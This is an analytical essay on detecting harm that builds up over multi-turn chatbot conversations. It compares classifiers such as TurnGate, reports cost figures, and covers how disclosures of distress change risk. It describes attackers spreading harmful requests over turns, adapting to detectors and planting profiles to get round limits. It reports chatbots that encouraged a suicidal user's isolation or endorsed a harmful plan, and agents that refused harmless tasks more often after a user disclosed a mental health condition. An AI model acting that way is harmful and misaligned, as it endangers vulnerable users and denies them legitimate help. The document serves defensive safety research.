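Models produce the labels used to train TurnGate. A program plays a user with a known harmful goal in chemistry or cybersecurity and spreads the request over several turns. After each reply, a judge model that is given the goal decides whether the user now has enough information to achieve it. The conversation stops at the first turn where the answer is yes, and that turn becomes the label. A second model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, checks that the information is sufficient at that turn and was insufficient one turn earlier. TurnGate is never given the goal.

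Shen and colleagues call the labels estimates, because an expert might need fewer turns than a beginner and another judge model might put the cutoff at a different point. They collected 8,000 harmful conversations this way and 8,000 harmless ones that use similar technical vocabulary.

Predicting this target is different from predicting whether a conversation is unsafe. Suppose $t^*$ is turn 6. A classifier trained on whole-conversation labels learns only that the conversation is harmful, so it may block at turn 2, when the user has received nothing dangerous. For TurnGate, a block at turn 2 is an error, a block at turn 6 is correct and a pass at turn 6 is a miss, though one of the scoring schemes gives the block at turn 2 partial credit of 2/6. The target also depends on the chatbot's replies. If the chatbot answers the same six questions with only general guidance, there may be no turn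 to block.

Shen and colleagues first trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to imitate the labels, giving more weight to turns where a mistake would be serious. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for letting early turns pass and blocking at $t^*$, and to penalise it for blocking too early, missing $t^*$ or interrupting a harmless conversation.

### Blocking too early and too late

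The first four rows of the table use Qwen3-4B and differ only in training. The first three numeric columns are shares of the harmful conversations.

| Detector | Blocked at $t^*$ | Blocked too early | Missed | Harmless conversations left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurnGate | 41.4% | 40.9% | 17.7% | 83.4% |
| Turn labels, costly turns weighted | 34.3% | 27.8% | 37.9% | 84.0% |
| Turn labels, equal weights | 16.3% | 9.8% | 73.8% | 93.0% |
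| One label per conversation | 28.2% | 62.9% | 8.9% | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.2 with a prompt | 13.9% | 7.3% | 78.7% | 82.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

TurnGate stopped 82.3% of the attacks, half of them at the labelled turn and half before it. It also interrupted about one in six harmless conversations. These were chosen to resemble attacks, so it should make fewer errors on ordinary chat.

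The model trained with one label per conversation missed fewer attacks than TurnGate, but it blocked most of them too early and interrupted 39% of the harmless conversations. Shen and colleagues conclude that precise timing requires turn-level labels, and that training with conversation labels did worse than every turn-level method. Their figures contradict the second claim. On the score that combines results from harmful and harmless conversations and gives partial credit for early blocks, the model trained on equally weighted turn labels reached 0.36, while the one trained on conversation labels reached 0.57. The equal-weight model probably learned to let almost everything pass, because a harmful conversation contains only one turn labeled "block" and a harmless one contains none. Turn labels helped only when the training also took into account how serious each kind of mistake is.

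The test cannot measure how late TurnGate would block an attack it missed, because every harmful conversation in the data ends at $t^*$. An attack that TurnGate hasn't blocked by then counts as missed, even if TurnGate would have blocked the next reply. When a reply gives information that completes a harmful act, blocking one turn later may be too late. But in the student's conversation, the harm grows over six replies, so an alarm at the third would still be useful.

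### Labels and explanations

The three designs need different labels and give a human reviewer different things to work with.

| Detector | Labels | Output for a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepContext | Malicious or harmless, for each sequence | A risk score after each user message |
| Classifier by Hu and colleagues | Harmful or safe, for each conversation | One score, with attention weights for messages and tokens |
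| TurnGate | The first reply that completes the harm | The reply it blocked |

Labeling whole conversations takes the least work, because an annotator can stop reading after finding one harmful reply. But these labels give the classifier no direct information about when the harm occurs. The network by Hu and colleagues has a second output that could score each message, but they left it untrained in their experiments.

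None of the three gives a reason in words. A reviewer can see where DeepContext's score rises, and Albrethsen and colleagues suggest using its memory as an audit trail, but that memory is 2,048 numbers, and a person can't read from them which earlier message mattered. Attention weights identify particular messages, but a heavily weighted message isn't always the cause of the verdict. TurnGate outputs a single digit, but its verdict is the easiest to check because the reviewer can read up to the blocked reply and judge whether a person would then have had enough to do harm.

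*Cognitive Firewall* (2026) criticises TurnGate and the training-free THRD for reducing a whole conversation to a single score. Its system runs separate checks on intent, context and consistency before the chatbot answers, so a reviewer can at least see which check failed.

*TRACE* (2026) describes a model that writes out its reasoning about the course of the conversation. A reviewer could apply some of its scoring rules by hand. For example, a conversation scores at least 3 if the turns together show a harmful direction that no single turn would suggest. The score rises to 4 if a natural, helpful answer to the current message would have to contain seriously harmful material. Written reasoning is easier to question than a score alone, but a model can write a plausible explanation for a wrong verdict.

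### From deliberate misuse to people in distress

All three designs were trained on attacks, in which a user tries to obtain something the chatbot should withhold. The student isn't trying to obtain anything harmful, and the harm at turns 181 to 186 comes from the chatbot. A classifier that has learned to detect a hidden purpose in the user's questions may therefore flag nothing.

Results vary widely even among tests of misuse. In tests by Mishra and colleagues, Qwen3Guard separated three-turn attacks written by people from real chats almost perfectly, with a score of 0.997, and did better than the network trained on the team's own signals. The same family of classifier caught only 36% of the attacks in the DeepContext test and 21% in the TurnGate test. Some of this variation may come from how researchers assemble the data, since *PsychoPass*, a working paper on attack detection, found a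 smaller signal after removing a confound of this kind.

TurnGate also missed more attacks when tested on a subject it wasn't trained on. After training on chemistry alone, it missed 50.3% of the cybersecurity attacks, compared with 20.8% after training on cybersecurity. After training on cybersecurity alone, it missed 41.2% of the chemistry attacks, compared with 11.8% after training on chemistry. Both subjects involve a user who gathers technical information, so they are much closer to each other than either is to a conversation about loneliness or suicide.

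Distress should be easier to detect than an attack in one respect. A person in distress may hide how bad things are, but usually has no reason to search for wording that the classifier will miss. Attackers adapt to a detector. When the simulated attacker was allowed more attempts against TurnGate, its success rate rose from 26% at the lowest limit to nearly 68% at the highest.

The definition of $t^*$ is harder to apply here. No reply at turns 181 to 186 completes a set of instructions, and there is no goal $g$ for a judge model to check against. A label would have to mark the turn at which the replies have become harmful to this user, and careful readers could choose different turns. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) describes a related approach in which experts set the latest turn by which a chatbot should intervene. Intervening earlier needn't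 count as an error under this approach, although it does for TurnGate. But clinicians don't always agree on which response is appropriate, so they would disagree on some of these labels too.

The right intervention also depends on the kind of harm. Blocking a reply and refusing to continue may suit an attack, but a refusal at turn 150 could leave the student with no response to their wish to die. Shen and colleagues suggest safe, supportive replies as future work.

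The closest counterpart for distress is the classifier in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026), which reads each user message with all earlier turns and labels it as safe, self-harm or harm to others. Licensed psychologists labelled the test conversations turn by turn, which shows that people can produce such labels for distress. The conversations were synthetic but based on real accounts of mental-health problems. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) also used simulated users. Clinicians wrote ten profiles that varied in suicide risk and in how openly the user disclosed it, from vague hints to direct statements. Similar variation would be useful in training data, since a classifier trained only on direct statements could miss a person who hints.

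Real conversations have not yet provided an equivalent test of a learned sequence model. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) draws on 20,000 conversations with Ash, a chatbot built for mental-health support. A separate classifier monitors the user's text for signs of suicide or self-harm, and a confirmed risk triggers closer monitoring for at most five turns, a limit set by hand. If the disclosure at turn 150 triggered it, the closer monitoring would end by turn 155 unless a later message triggered it again. The replies that encourage the student to withdraw from their family begin 26 turns after that.

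A classifier may also need information about who is speaking. *HRGuard* (2026) tested a system that blocks help with manipulating a partner or relative. Without information on whether the user was the abuser or the victim, the system still detected abusers but became somewhat less helpful to victims. Abusers and victims may describe the same controlling behaviour in similar words, and a classifier trained mainly on attackers has few examples of victims from which to learn the difference.

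## Reading the conversation again after a disclosure

A safety system usually has no information about a user except what they type, so evidence that the user is a victim, a child or in danger may appear only late in a conversation. In the student's conversation, the system has already classified 149 turns when the user says, at turn 150, that they wish to die.

The system can use that disclosure to judge later messages and replies, and to re-classify earlier turns.

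Forward reading could trigger the alarm sooner for turns 181 to 186. Suppose knowing about the wish to die adds 0.2 to the score of each reply that encourages the student to withdraw from their family. With the settings used earlier ($k = 0.25$ and $h = 0.5$), the cumulative sum would trigger the alarm at turn 182 instead of turn 184.

Rereading the earlier turns can change the reply at turn 150, though it is too late to change the reply at turn 120, which the student has already read. If the chatbot has given facts about a medicine to someone who may be in danger, it can now ask whether they are safe. A human reviewer would also see turns 120 and 150 side by side.

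### From a disclosure to a note

A system that reads in both directions needs four steps:

1. Detect the disclosure.
2. Decide which past turns it bears on.
3. Score those turns again, together with the disclosure.
4. Carry a short note forward, with an expiry date.

Detection is easiest when the user speaks plainly. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) compared one model's replies to different warning signs. The odds that a reply pointed to a specific source of help were 27 times as high after a statement of suicidal thoughts as after an expression of hopelessness. If hopelessness led to such a referral 10% of the time, for example, that odds ratio would mean that suicidal thoughts led to one 75% of the time, or 7.5 times as often. A detector with the same gap would miss many people who only hint.

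The way a user frames a crisis can also change how a model responds. In a case from *Lost in Delusion* (2026), a simulated school principal tells the model OLMo-3-7B about suicidal thoughts. The model responded with concern and suggested talking to a professional when the principal spoke only of distress, but it endorsed the harmful plan when the principal expressed a comparable crisis through a spiritual delusion. A detector that has learned the usual wording of despair could also miss a crisis expressed in spiritual terms.

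Research on attacks offers a useful example for the next step. *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions* (2026) includes instructions for a language model to look back from the turn where a conversation became harmful and pick out the earlier turns that contributed. The model has to choose turns whose information the user later reused or combined, not every turn that looks risky, and give a reason for each. But the instructions also include the user's harmful goal, which a system reacting to a disclosure would not have. That system would have to identify which earlier turns would mean something different if the disclosure were true.

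The answer depends on the kind of disclosure. The table shows one possible arrangement.

| Disclosure | Earlier turns to judge again | How long to keep the note |
|---|---|---|
| An intention to harm someone | Questions about that person or about ways to cause harm | A fixed period, restarted by any new threat |
| A crisis, such as a wish to die | Questions about medicines, talk of isolation, farewells | Days or weeks, restarted by any new sign of crisis |
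| An age under 18 | Replies unsuitable for a minor, such as romantic role-play | Until the user turns 18 |
| A harmless reason for a question | The questions that it explains | The current conversation |

The system can score an old turn again by reading only that turn and the disclosure. The prefix at turn 150 has 45,000 tokens, while turns 120 and 150 together have 600. Judging the pair alone keeps the rest of the conversation from diluting the relevant text, although the question may need a neighbouring turn or two for context.

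The new score also has to enter the cumulative sum at the right point. Suppose the system scores the user's messages, and the disclosure at turn 150 raises the score of the medicine question at turn 120 from 0.10 to 0.60. If the system recalculates the sum from turn 120, the sum rises to 0.35 there, but the next three harmless turns bring it back to zero, so the sum at turn 150 doesn't change. The system should instead add the extra 0.35 at turn 150, because the question became worrying only then. The disclosure itself scores 0.95 and raises the sum to 0.70, so the addition brings it to 1.05. For a student who had asked about photosynthesis, the sum would stay at 0.70.

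The note should record facts rather than a diagnosis. A later classifier can use an entry such as "At turn 150 the user said they wished to die; at turn 120 they had asked about a medicine." The label "suicidal user" is shorter, but nobody could check it or tell when it had stopped being true.

### Turn 120 by Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule shows how much the old question should matter after the disclosure. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. Let $H$ be the hypothesis that the user is planning to harm themselves, $\bar{H}$ the opposite, $E_1$ the medicine question and $E_2$ the disclosure. Then

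$$\frac{P(H \mid E_1, E_2)}{P(\bar{H} \mid E_1, E_2)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\bar{H})} \times \frac{P(E_1 \mid H)}{P(E_1 \mid \bar{H})} \times \frac{P(E_2 \mid H)}{P(E_2 \mid \bar{H})}.$$

The last two fractions are likelihood ratios. Each compares how often people planning self-harm would write such a message with how often other people would.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 1 user in 1,000 is planning self-harm, so the starting odds are 1 to 999. Users planning self-harm are 5 times as likely as others to ask the medicine question, and 200 times as likely to say they wish to die.

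| What the system takes into account | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither message | 1 to 999 | 0.1% |
| The medicine question | 5 to 999 | 0.5% |
| The disclosure | 200 to 999 | 17% |
| Both | 1,000 to 999 | 50% |

At turn 120, the question raises the probability by less than half a percentage point, and the system is right to let it pass. After the disclosure, the same question raises the probability from 17% to 50%. A question about photosynthesis would have a likelihood ratio of about 1 and leave the probability at 17%.

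Multiplying the two ratios assumes that the messages are independent within each group. It means that those who ask about the medicine are no more likely than the rest to say they wish to die, both among people who are planning self-harm and among people who aren't. This is doubtful in practice, because someone in treatment for depression may ask about their tablets and also say they wish to die, without planning anything. If many users are like this, the question is weaker evidence of planning once the system has accounted for the disclosure. If the question's ratio were 2 rather than 5, the probability would be 29% instead of 50%.

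If the messages really were independent, the system would not need to go back at all. It could store the ratio of 5 at turn 120 and multiply it by 200 at turn 150. Reading backwards helps when the disclosure changes the weight of the earlier message, because the correct ratio is then

$$\frac{P(E_1 \mid H, E_2)}{P(E_1 \mid \bar{H}, E_2)},$$

and the system can't know at turn 120 what $E_2$ will be.

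### The same text judged for different people

No published study seems to have re-run a classifier on early turns with a later disclosure included and measured how many of its verdicts improved. Weilnhammer and colleagues leave even scoring turns in context to future work. The closest evidence comes from tests that give the judge different information about the user while keeping the text the same.

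For *Safe for Whom?* (2025), Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues collected advice on health and money from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A judge model rated the safety of each reply twice on a seven-point scale, once without information about the user and once with a user profile written by a professional. The replies scored about 5 ("safe") without the profile and about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when the profile described a highly vulnerable user.

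Scores for users with low vulnerability stayed the same or rose when the judge had their profiles, so the presence of a profile did not by itself lower scores. The judge's ratings may still have depended more on the misfortunes listed in a vulnerable user's profile than on any danger in the advice, and Kempermann and colleagues did not formally check the ratings against human experts. When they added one, three or five facts from the profile to each question put to the chatbot, a judge without the profile still rated the new replies safer than a judge with it did. A chatbot that has received a disclosure may therefore still need a separate check on its reply.

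Dedicated safety classifiers have done badly at this kind of task. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (Kim et al., 2025) tested 18 models on requests that are harmless from most people but risky from someone with a particular illness or criminal record. The models received the user's profile with each request, yet on average refused only 18.6% of the risky requests. Three versions of Llama Guard, a safety classifier, refused between 4% and 6%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best at 64%, but it also refused 30% of requests that were harmless given the user's profile. These are older models, and the test counts only a refusal as safe, which is a poor standard for someone in distress.

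Training can teach a classifier to use such information. *MedGuardBench* (Khosravi, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could judge if a prescription was safe for a particular patient. Removing the patient's profile hardly changed the accuracy of models without extra training, so they were barely using it. Models trained with profiles were 12 to 20 percentage points more accurate than the same models trained without them.

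The training also led the models to flag safe prescriptions merely because the profile listed a chronic illness or several medicines. Khosravi and colleagues then trained them to write out how each risk applied to the patient before deciding whether to flag the prescription. For one version of Qwen3Guard, false alarms rose from 14% to 23% with the initial training and fell to 12% with the written check, while recall stayed at 96%. The check reduced false alarms in nine of the twelve models and increased them in the other three.

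A re-classification system could use this check. Before raising the score of turn 120, it would have to explain how the wish to die changes the meaning of that question. A chemistry question at turn 119 would keep its score unless the system could give a similar reason. The analogy has limits because a prescription comes with an orderly medical record, while a disclosure is one sentence in a long chat.

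### Disclosures that lower the risk

Some disclosures make an earlier question less worrying. If the student says at turn 125 that their pharmacology exam is next week, the medicine question has an ordinary explanation. If people who aren't planning self-harm are three times as likely to offer this explanation as people who are, it would cut the probability that the student is planning self-harm from 0.5% after the question to 0.17%. But if the student then disclosed the wish to die at turn 150, the probability would still rise to about 25%. A student with an exam can also be suicidal, so the system should never treat an innocent explanation as settling the matter.

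*Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) studies how chatbots respond to such explanations, using 398 requests that sound harmful but have a harmless purpose. After each request, a simulated user either explained that purpose or only complained, rephrased the request or made small talk. One judge measured how much of the information the user legitimately needed appeared anywhere in the conversation. Another rated the harmfulness of the worst reply from 1 to 5, with 4 or more counting as harmful.

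| Model | Needed information, no explanation | Needed information, with explanation | Harmfulness, no explanation | Harmfulness, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28.5% | 49.9% | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.8% | 65.4% | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.2% | 71.2% | 2.3 | 3.6 |

All three models became more useful after an explanation, but the drop in safety varied a great deal. Every explanation in the test was true, so the test doesn't measure how often a chatbot would be fooled by someone with a harmful purpose who typed the same sentence.

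*SAFETY SENTRY* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) suggests a way to limit that danger. It presents a classifier trained for AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. The classifier uses stored information about the user to decide whether to allow an action, ask the user or refuse. If the profile describes a cautious user, even a routine action can require confirmation. But some actions are unacceptable whatever the user intends, and the training data include profiles that an attacker has planted to get round those limits. For a chatbot, an innocent explanation could likewise settle an ambiguous question without permitting a reply that would be dangerous whoever received it. Asking the user is also often the best response to a question like the one at turn 120.

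### OpenAI's safety summaries

Chatbots have struggled to take a warning sign into account even when the request follows it in the same message, which seems an easier task than rereading earlier turns after a disclosure. *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses* (2025) tested messages in which a sign of distress came just before a factual question. Models responded appropriately much less often than 16 human therapists, and larger models did no better overall.

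On 14 May 2026, OpenAI announced that it had trained ChatGPT to use earlier parts of a conversation when interpreting a later request. It had also introduced "safety summaries", short factual notes that carry information about earlier signs of danger from one conversation to another. A model trained for safety reasoning writes the summaries. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when relevant to a serious safety concern. Mental health experts helped decide when the system should create a summary and how long it should matter.

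If the student closed the chat at turn 150 and asked about a medicine in a new one the next day, the new conversation would look harmless by itself, but a safety summary could supply the missing disclosure. Both changes mainly use a disclosure to interpret the messages that come after it. OpenAI doesn't describe rescoring earlier turns, although a summary could mention an earlier question.

OpenAI reported these increases in safe responses on its own tests.

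| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations, with GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

The tests were internal and used deliberately difficult cases, and the announcement gives no starting rates. A 50% increase could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The starting rate can't have been above 67%, because the result would then exceed 100%. If OpenAI meant percentage points, it was at most 50%. Either way, the earlier model failed in at least a third of the long self-harm conversations in this test. Seven months earlier, OpenAI had estimated over 95% reliability in long conversations, so the two tests must have differed considerably in difficulty or in what they counted as success.

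The figures measure ChatGPT's replies, not a classifier's recall. OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate, such as how often the system writes a summary about someone who was never in danger. It found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without the summaries. This suggests that the summaries don't make ordinary chats worse, but most of those users presumably had nothing alarming in their summaries, so the finding is weak evidence about people who would be affected by a mistaken one.

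In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score matters more, because a later conversation may depend on the summary. If the scale starts at 1, an average of 4.34 could mean that two thirds of the summaries had a small slip and the rest were perfect, or that one in six got the lowest mark and the rest got full marks. OpenAI would need to publish the distribution of scores to show which is closer.

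An accurate note might not be enough either. Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in *Risk and Refusal* and told some of them that the user's message expressed suicidal thoughts. Those models engaged with the user more often, but their replies were not reliably less risky and were sometimes riskier. A note about what happened therefore needs to come with good training or instructions on how the chatbot should respond.

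### Tests on new and old accounts

Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, published in October 2026, is an outside test of how ChatGPT reacts to disclosures. It examined the settings that OpenAI turns on for accounts it knows or suspects belong to teenagers. Parents who link their account to their child's can receive an alert when OpenAI's systems detect a high-risk conversation.

Testers opened more than a dozen free accounts with no chat history and linked each to a parent's account. They played four invented teenagers in crisis, in conversations lasting from under five minutes to an hour. Every conversation contained explicit disclosures about suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder, but none produced an alert.

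Two accounts with weeks of history did produce alerts, but only four in total. On one account, before the teen settings launched, testers sent 541 messages that psychiatrists had judged serious enough to need a crisis referral. These led to two alerts, one three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after it. On the other account, after the launch, 251 such messages also led to two alerts, each within an hour.

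Common Sense Media concludes that alerts depend more on an account's history than on the severity of a disclosure. If so, the system would resemble an accumulated risk score with no rule for a single urgent message. But the older accounts also sent many more serious messages, and produced roughly one alert for every 200. If each serious message had a 1 in 200 chance of causing an alert, regardless of history, a dozen new accounts sending 20 each would still have a 30% chance of producing no alerts. The new accounts were also free, while the older ones were paid. The tests are therefore better evidence that the alerts missed explicit disclosures than of why they did.

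OpenAI objected to the timing. It told Common Sense Media that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work. In the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds*, a spokesperson said that most of the testing may have ended before the parental controls were active. Common Sense Media checked its accounts and found that some had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. It stood by its interpretation. The objection could explain part of the silence, but not the missing alerts on accounts that had been linked long enough. (The institute that ran the tests gets some of its funding from the OpenAI Foundation.)

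The objection doesn't apply to the age tests. On several accounts registered to 19-year-olds, testers sent about 1,000 messages over seven days and said they were 13 and in middle school. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but the accounts never switched to the teen settings, and ChatGPT never asked for proof of age. OpenAI has said that stated age is one of the signals it uses to estimate a user's age. ChatGPT had evidently picked up the disclosure, so the failure came at a later step, when the disclosure should have changed how the system treated the account.

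### Jokes, stigma and stored notes

People also say they want to die after a bad exam, when quoting a song, or when writing a character's lines. The ratio of 200 in the Bayes example assumes such uses are rare. Among users who say it without meaning it ten times as often, the ratio would be 20, and the probability after both messages would fall from 50% to 9%. So the system has to consider how the user said it before revising old scores.

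A retraction is hard to interpret because someone who regrets a sincere disclosure has as much reason to call it a joke as someone who was joking. If people who aren't planning self-harm are twice as likely to retract as people who are, a retraction lowers the probability that someone is planning it from 50% to 33%. That may justify a gentler response, but not erasing the disclosure. In one of Common Sense Media's tests, a tester using a 13-year-old's account described three days without sleep and hearing voices, then said it was a joke and asked ChatGPT to forget it. ChatGPT said it had removed the disclosures from its memory, but still recommended speaking to an adult.

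A true disclosure can also lead a system to treat someone worse. Yildirim (2026), in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, gave AI agents identical tasks with and without a short description of the user. One version of the description ended with "I have a mental health condition." Claude Opus 4.5 refused harmless tasks 28% of the time with no description, 38% with the description alone and 46% with the added sentence. The corresponding rates for Claude Haiku 4.5 were 19%, 28% and 32%.

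Most of the increase for Haiku, and more than half for Opus, came from the ordinary description. The effect of the disclosure was usually modest and wasn't always statistically reliable after Yildirim corrected for the number of comparisons. The agents may have been trying to protect a vulnerable person, so the result doesn't prove prejudice. But a user who can no longer get help with a harmless task is still worse off, and may decide to say less next time. A note about a crisis should therefore affect only requests that the crisis makes riskier, so the student should still get help with photosynthesis after turn 150.

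Storing the note also creates a privacy risk, since it records one of the most private things a person can say. Someone who shares the account might learn of the disclosure from a changed reply, and an employee or a thief might read the note directly. OpenAI is developing a system that would reduce part of this risk for business customers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* (2026). The system looks for patterns across interactions while the content stays in storage that the customer controls, and it sends OpenAI only a limited signal about the type of risk. A similar design for personal chats could signal that extra care is necessary without revealing the student's words, but a later classifier would then lack the details it needs to judge which requests relate to the disclosure.

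An expiry date on safety summaries limits the exposure, but OpenAI didn't say in its announcement how long it keeps them. For comparison, OpenAI may keep copies of temporary chats for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

The note could also lose weight gradually. Suppose that the logarithm of its likelihood ratio halves every week, so that after $t$ days the ratio is

$$L(t) = 200^{\,2^{-t/7}}.$$

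The ratio falls from 200 to 14 after one week, 3.8 after two and 1.9 after three. If the student asked about a medicine in a new conversation after one week, the note would raise the estimated probability from 0.5% to 6.6%. After three weeks, the note would raise it only to about 1%, so keeping such a sensitive record would bring little benefit. But a person's danger may not fade at this rate, so the rate would have to come from clinical evidence, and any new sign of crisis should restart the decay.

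## Computing cost and lost context, design by design

Keeping a note about a disclosure takes very little computing. Rereading the conversation takes more, and an operator that rereads constantly uses that extra computing on every conversation, although nearly all of them are harmless.

### Tokens read

Suppose a conversation has $n$ turns of $L$ tokens each. Reading it once at the end covers $n$ turns. Reading $N$ windows of $W$ turns covers $NW$ turns. Reading the latest $W$ turns after every turn covers slightly less than $nW$, because fewer than $W$ turns exist at the first $W-1$ readings. Reading the whole prefix after every turn covers $1 + 2 + \dots + n$ turns. Multiplying each count by $L$ gives the number of tokens.

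| Design | Turns read | Tokens for the student's 200 turns |
|---|---|---|
| One reading at the end | $n$ | 60,000 |
| Each turn once, alone | $n$ | 60,000 |
| Windows of 10, stride 5 | $NW$ | 117,000 |
| Last 10 turns, after every turn | $nW - W(W-1)/2$ | 586,500 |
| Whole prefix, after every turn | $n(n+1)/2$ | 6,030,000 |
| One rereading at a disclosure in turn $d = 150$ | $d$ | 45,000 extra |

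If the conversation ran to 400 turns, the windows would use about twice as many tokens, but reading the whole prefix each time would use four times as many, or 24 million.

These figures leave out the policy, which the classifier rereads for every judgement. A policy of 1,000 tokens would add 39,000 tokens to the 39 windows and 200,000 to either design that runs after every turn. On texts of 32,000 words, the chunked system in *LongGuard* processed 2.94 times as many tokens as a single reading. It reads each text twice, once whole and once in pieces, which accounts for a factor of two, and the repeated instructions probably explain most of the rest.

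Chunking also adds more false alarms as the number of pieces grows. On texts of that length, the false-alarm rate was 35% with 64 pieces and 75% with 512. *LongGuard* also tested a method that needs less computation than chunking, which sharpens attention in the heads that best pick out harmful passages. This took at most 1.76 times the tokens of a single reading and raised average F1 by about 12 points, compared with 17 for chunking. It works only if the operator can change the classifier's internals.

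Computation depends on the length of each text as well as the total number of tokens, because a standard language model compares each token with all the tokens before it. A text of $m$ tokens needs about $m^2/2$ comparisons, which is 1.8 billion for the full transcript. The 39 windows together contain twice as many tokens but need only 176 million comparisons, about a tenth as many. Albrethsen and colleagues argue that this quadratic growth makes it impractical to reread the whole history in real time, though caching weakens their objection.

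### Stored results

When a language model reads a token, it calculates numbers that it uses again to process later tokens. *SwiftCache* (2026) explains how serving systems store these numbers and reuse them when a later request begins with the same text. This technique, called prefix caching, suits conversations because each request repeats everything that came before.

With caching, a classifier that rereads the student's prefix at turn 151 only processes turn 151. Over the whole conversation, it processes each turn once, or 60,000 tokens in total. In a format like Llama Guard's, the policy comes first and can stay in the cache, but the instruction on how to answer comes last, so the classifier has to process it every time. If that instruction takes 50 tokens, the total is about 70,000 tokens instead of six million.

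Caching reduces computation but not dilution. *Intent-Aware Caching for Efficient LLM Serving* (2026) notes that it leaves the model's output unchanged, so a classifier that misses six harmful turns among 194 harmless ones will still miss them.

The saving also depends on available memory. According to *PATTON* (2026), the serving program vLLM keeps stored results until it needs the space, then has to recompute any it discarded. If the student comes back after a week, the classifier will probably have to reprocess the whole prefix.

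Sliding windows benefit much less from caching. *Fairway* (2026) explains that vLLM stores results in blocks of 16 tokens and reuses a block only if everything before it matches. When the window moves from turns 111–120 to turns 112–121, nine of the ten turns stay the same, but the text after the policy starts differently. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) notes that changing even one token at the start of a prompt forces the model to recompute all of it. With caching, reading the last ten turns each time therefore means processing about eight times as many uncached tokens as reading the whole prefix.

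Some systems reuse earlier results for text that has since moved. *KV-LTM* (2026) warns that this may not give the same result as processing the text again. *ContextPilot* (2025) reports that approximate matching lowers accuracy and that the errors compound over several turns.

A simpler solution is to move the start of the window less often. The window could grow from 11 turns to 20, then drop the oldest 10 and grow again. The classifier would still give a verdict after every turn, but with caching it would process about 114,000 tokens instead of 586,500. But the harmful turns would be somewhat more diluted. At turn 186, they would make up 6 of the 16 turns in the window instead of 6 of 10.

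### A cheap classifier in front of a strong one

An operator can also give most of the reading to a cheap classifier that passes doubtful cases to a stronger one. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, give the cost as

$$C = C_1 + f\,C_2,$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the costs of the two classifiers and $f$ is the share of harmless cases that the first passes on. They ignore harmful cases because these are so rare. If the first classifier costs 2% as much as the second and passes on 10% of cases, the pair costs 12% as much as using the second for everything.

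Pereira's *SafeChat* describes how the food-delivery company DoorDash uses this arrangement. Customers, couriers and restaurants exchange more than 4 million chat messages a day, and DoorDash wants to check each one before delivering it. A large language model would take 2 to 10 seconds per message, so a small classifier first clears the obviously safe ones, generally in under 100 milliseconds. Fewer than 10% go on to the large model, which scores each message on several scales, such as how threatening or profane it is. Depending on the scores, the system may censor a word, block the message or cancel the order.

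Incidents driven by verbal abuse fell by roughly 50% after the launch. Pereira reports no comparison group, so other changes may have contributed. DoorDash's system also judges messages one at a time, in contacts that last at most 40 minutes, so its success is weak evidence about harm that builds up over 200 turns.

The second classifier can't correct what the first one misses, so if the first passes on 80% of harmful cases, the system's recall can't exceed 80%. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes a margin around the threshold that determines which cases go further. A wider margin takes more compute but misses less harm. With a threshold of 0.5 and a margin of 0.15, all six of the student's harmful replies, which score between 0.35 and 0.45, would go to the stronger classifier. With a margin of 0.05, only the replies at turns 184 and 186 would. In the paper's tests,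 F1 was almost the same with both margins on four of five data sets, but sympathetic-sounding harm may fall in the middle range more often.

The stronger classifier also needs the surrounding turns. If it receives only the reply at turn 184, it may be as uncertain about that reply as the first classifier was.

### The chatbot's internal states

A chatbot processes the conversation before each reply, and a classifier can reuse the results. *ShieldHead* (Xuan, Mao and colleagues, 2025) attaches a small network to a chatbot's last layer. After each token, the network estimates the risk in the text so far. This adds 0.4 milliseconds to the 48 that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters takes to write a token.

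ShieldHead's average F1 was 79.3% on user messages and 84.3% on replies, compared with 74.1% and 81.5% for Llama Guard 3. WildGuard came close, at 78.0% and 84.1%, so ShieldHead's main advantage is speed. The texts were short, with each collection's average length between 8 and 111 words by *LongGuard*'s count.

This approach has another advantage in the student's case. When the chatbot writes its reply at turn 181, its internal states may reflect both the medicine question and the wish to die, provided that both are still in its context. A classifier could then use those states without rereading the conversation. Tests on such short texts can't show whether this works over 60 turns.

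Dilution can also affect a probe, a small classifier that reads internal states. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that probes that average over every token do worse on long inputs, so they calculated an exponentially weighted average and used its highest value.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) studied probes that detect requests for help with hacking. Probes trained on short texts did poorly on long ones, and training on long texts cost more than ten times as much. One of their solutions averages over ten tokens at a time and keeps the highest average, much like a very short sliding window. They also let a probe decide the clear cases and sent the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost.

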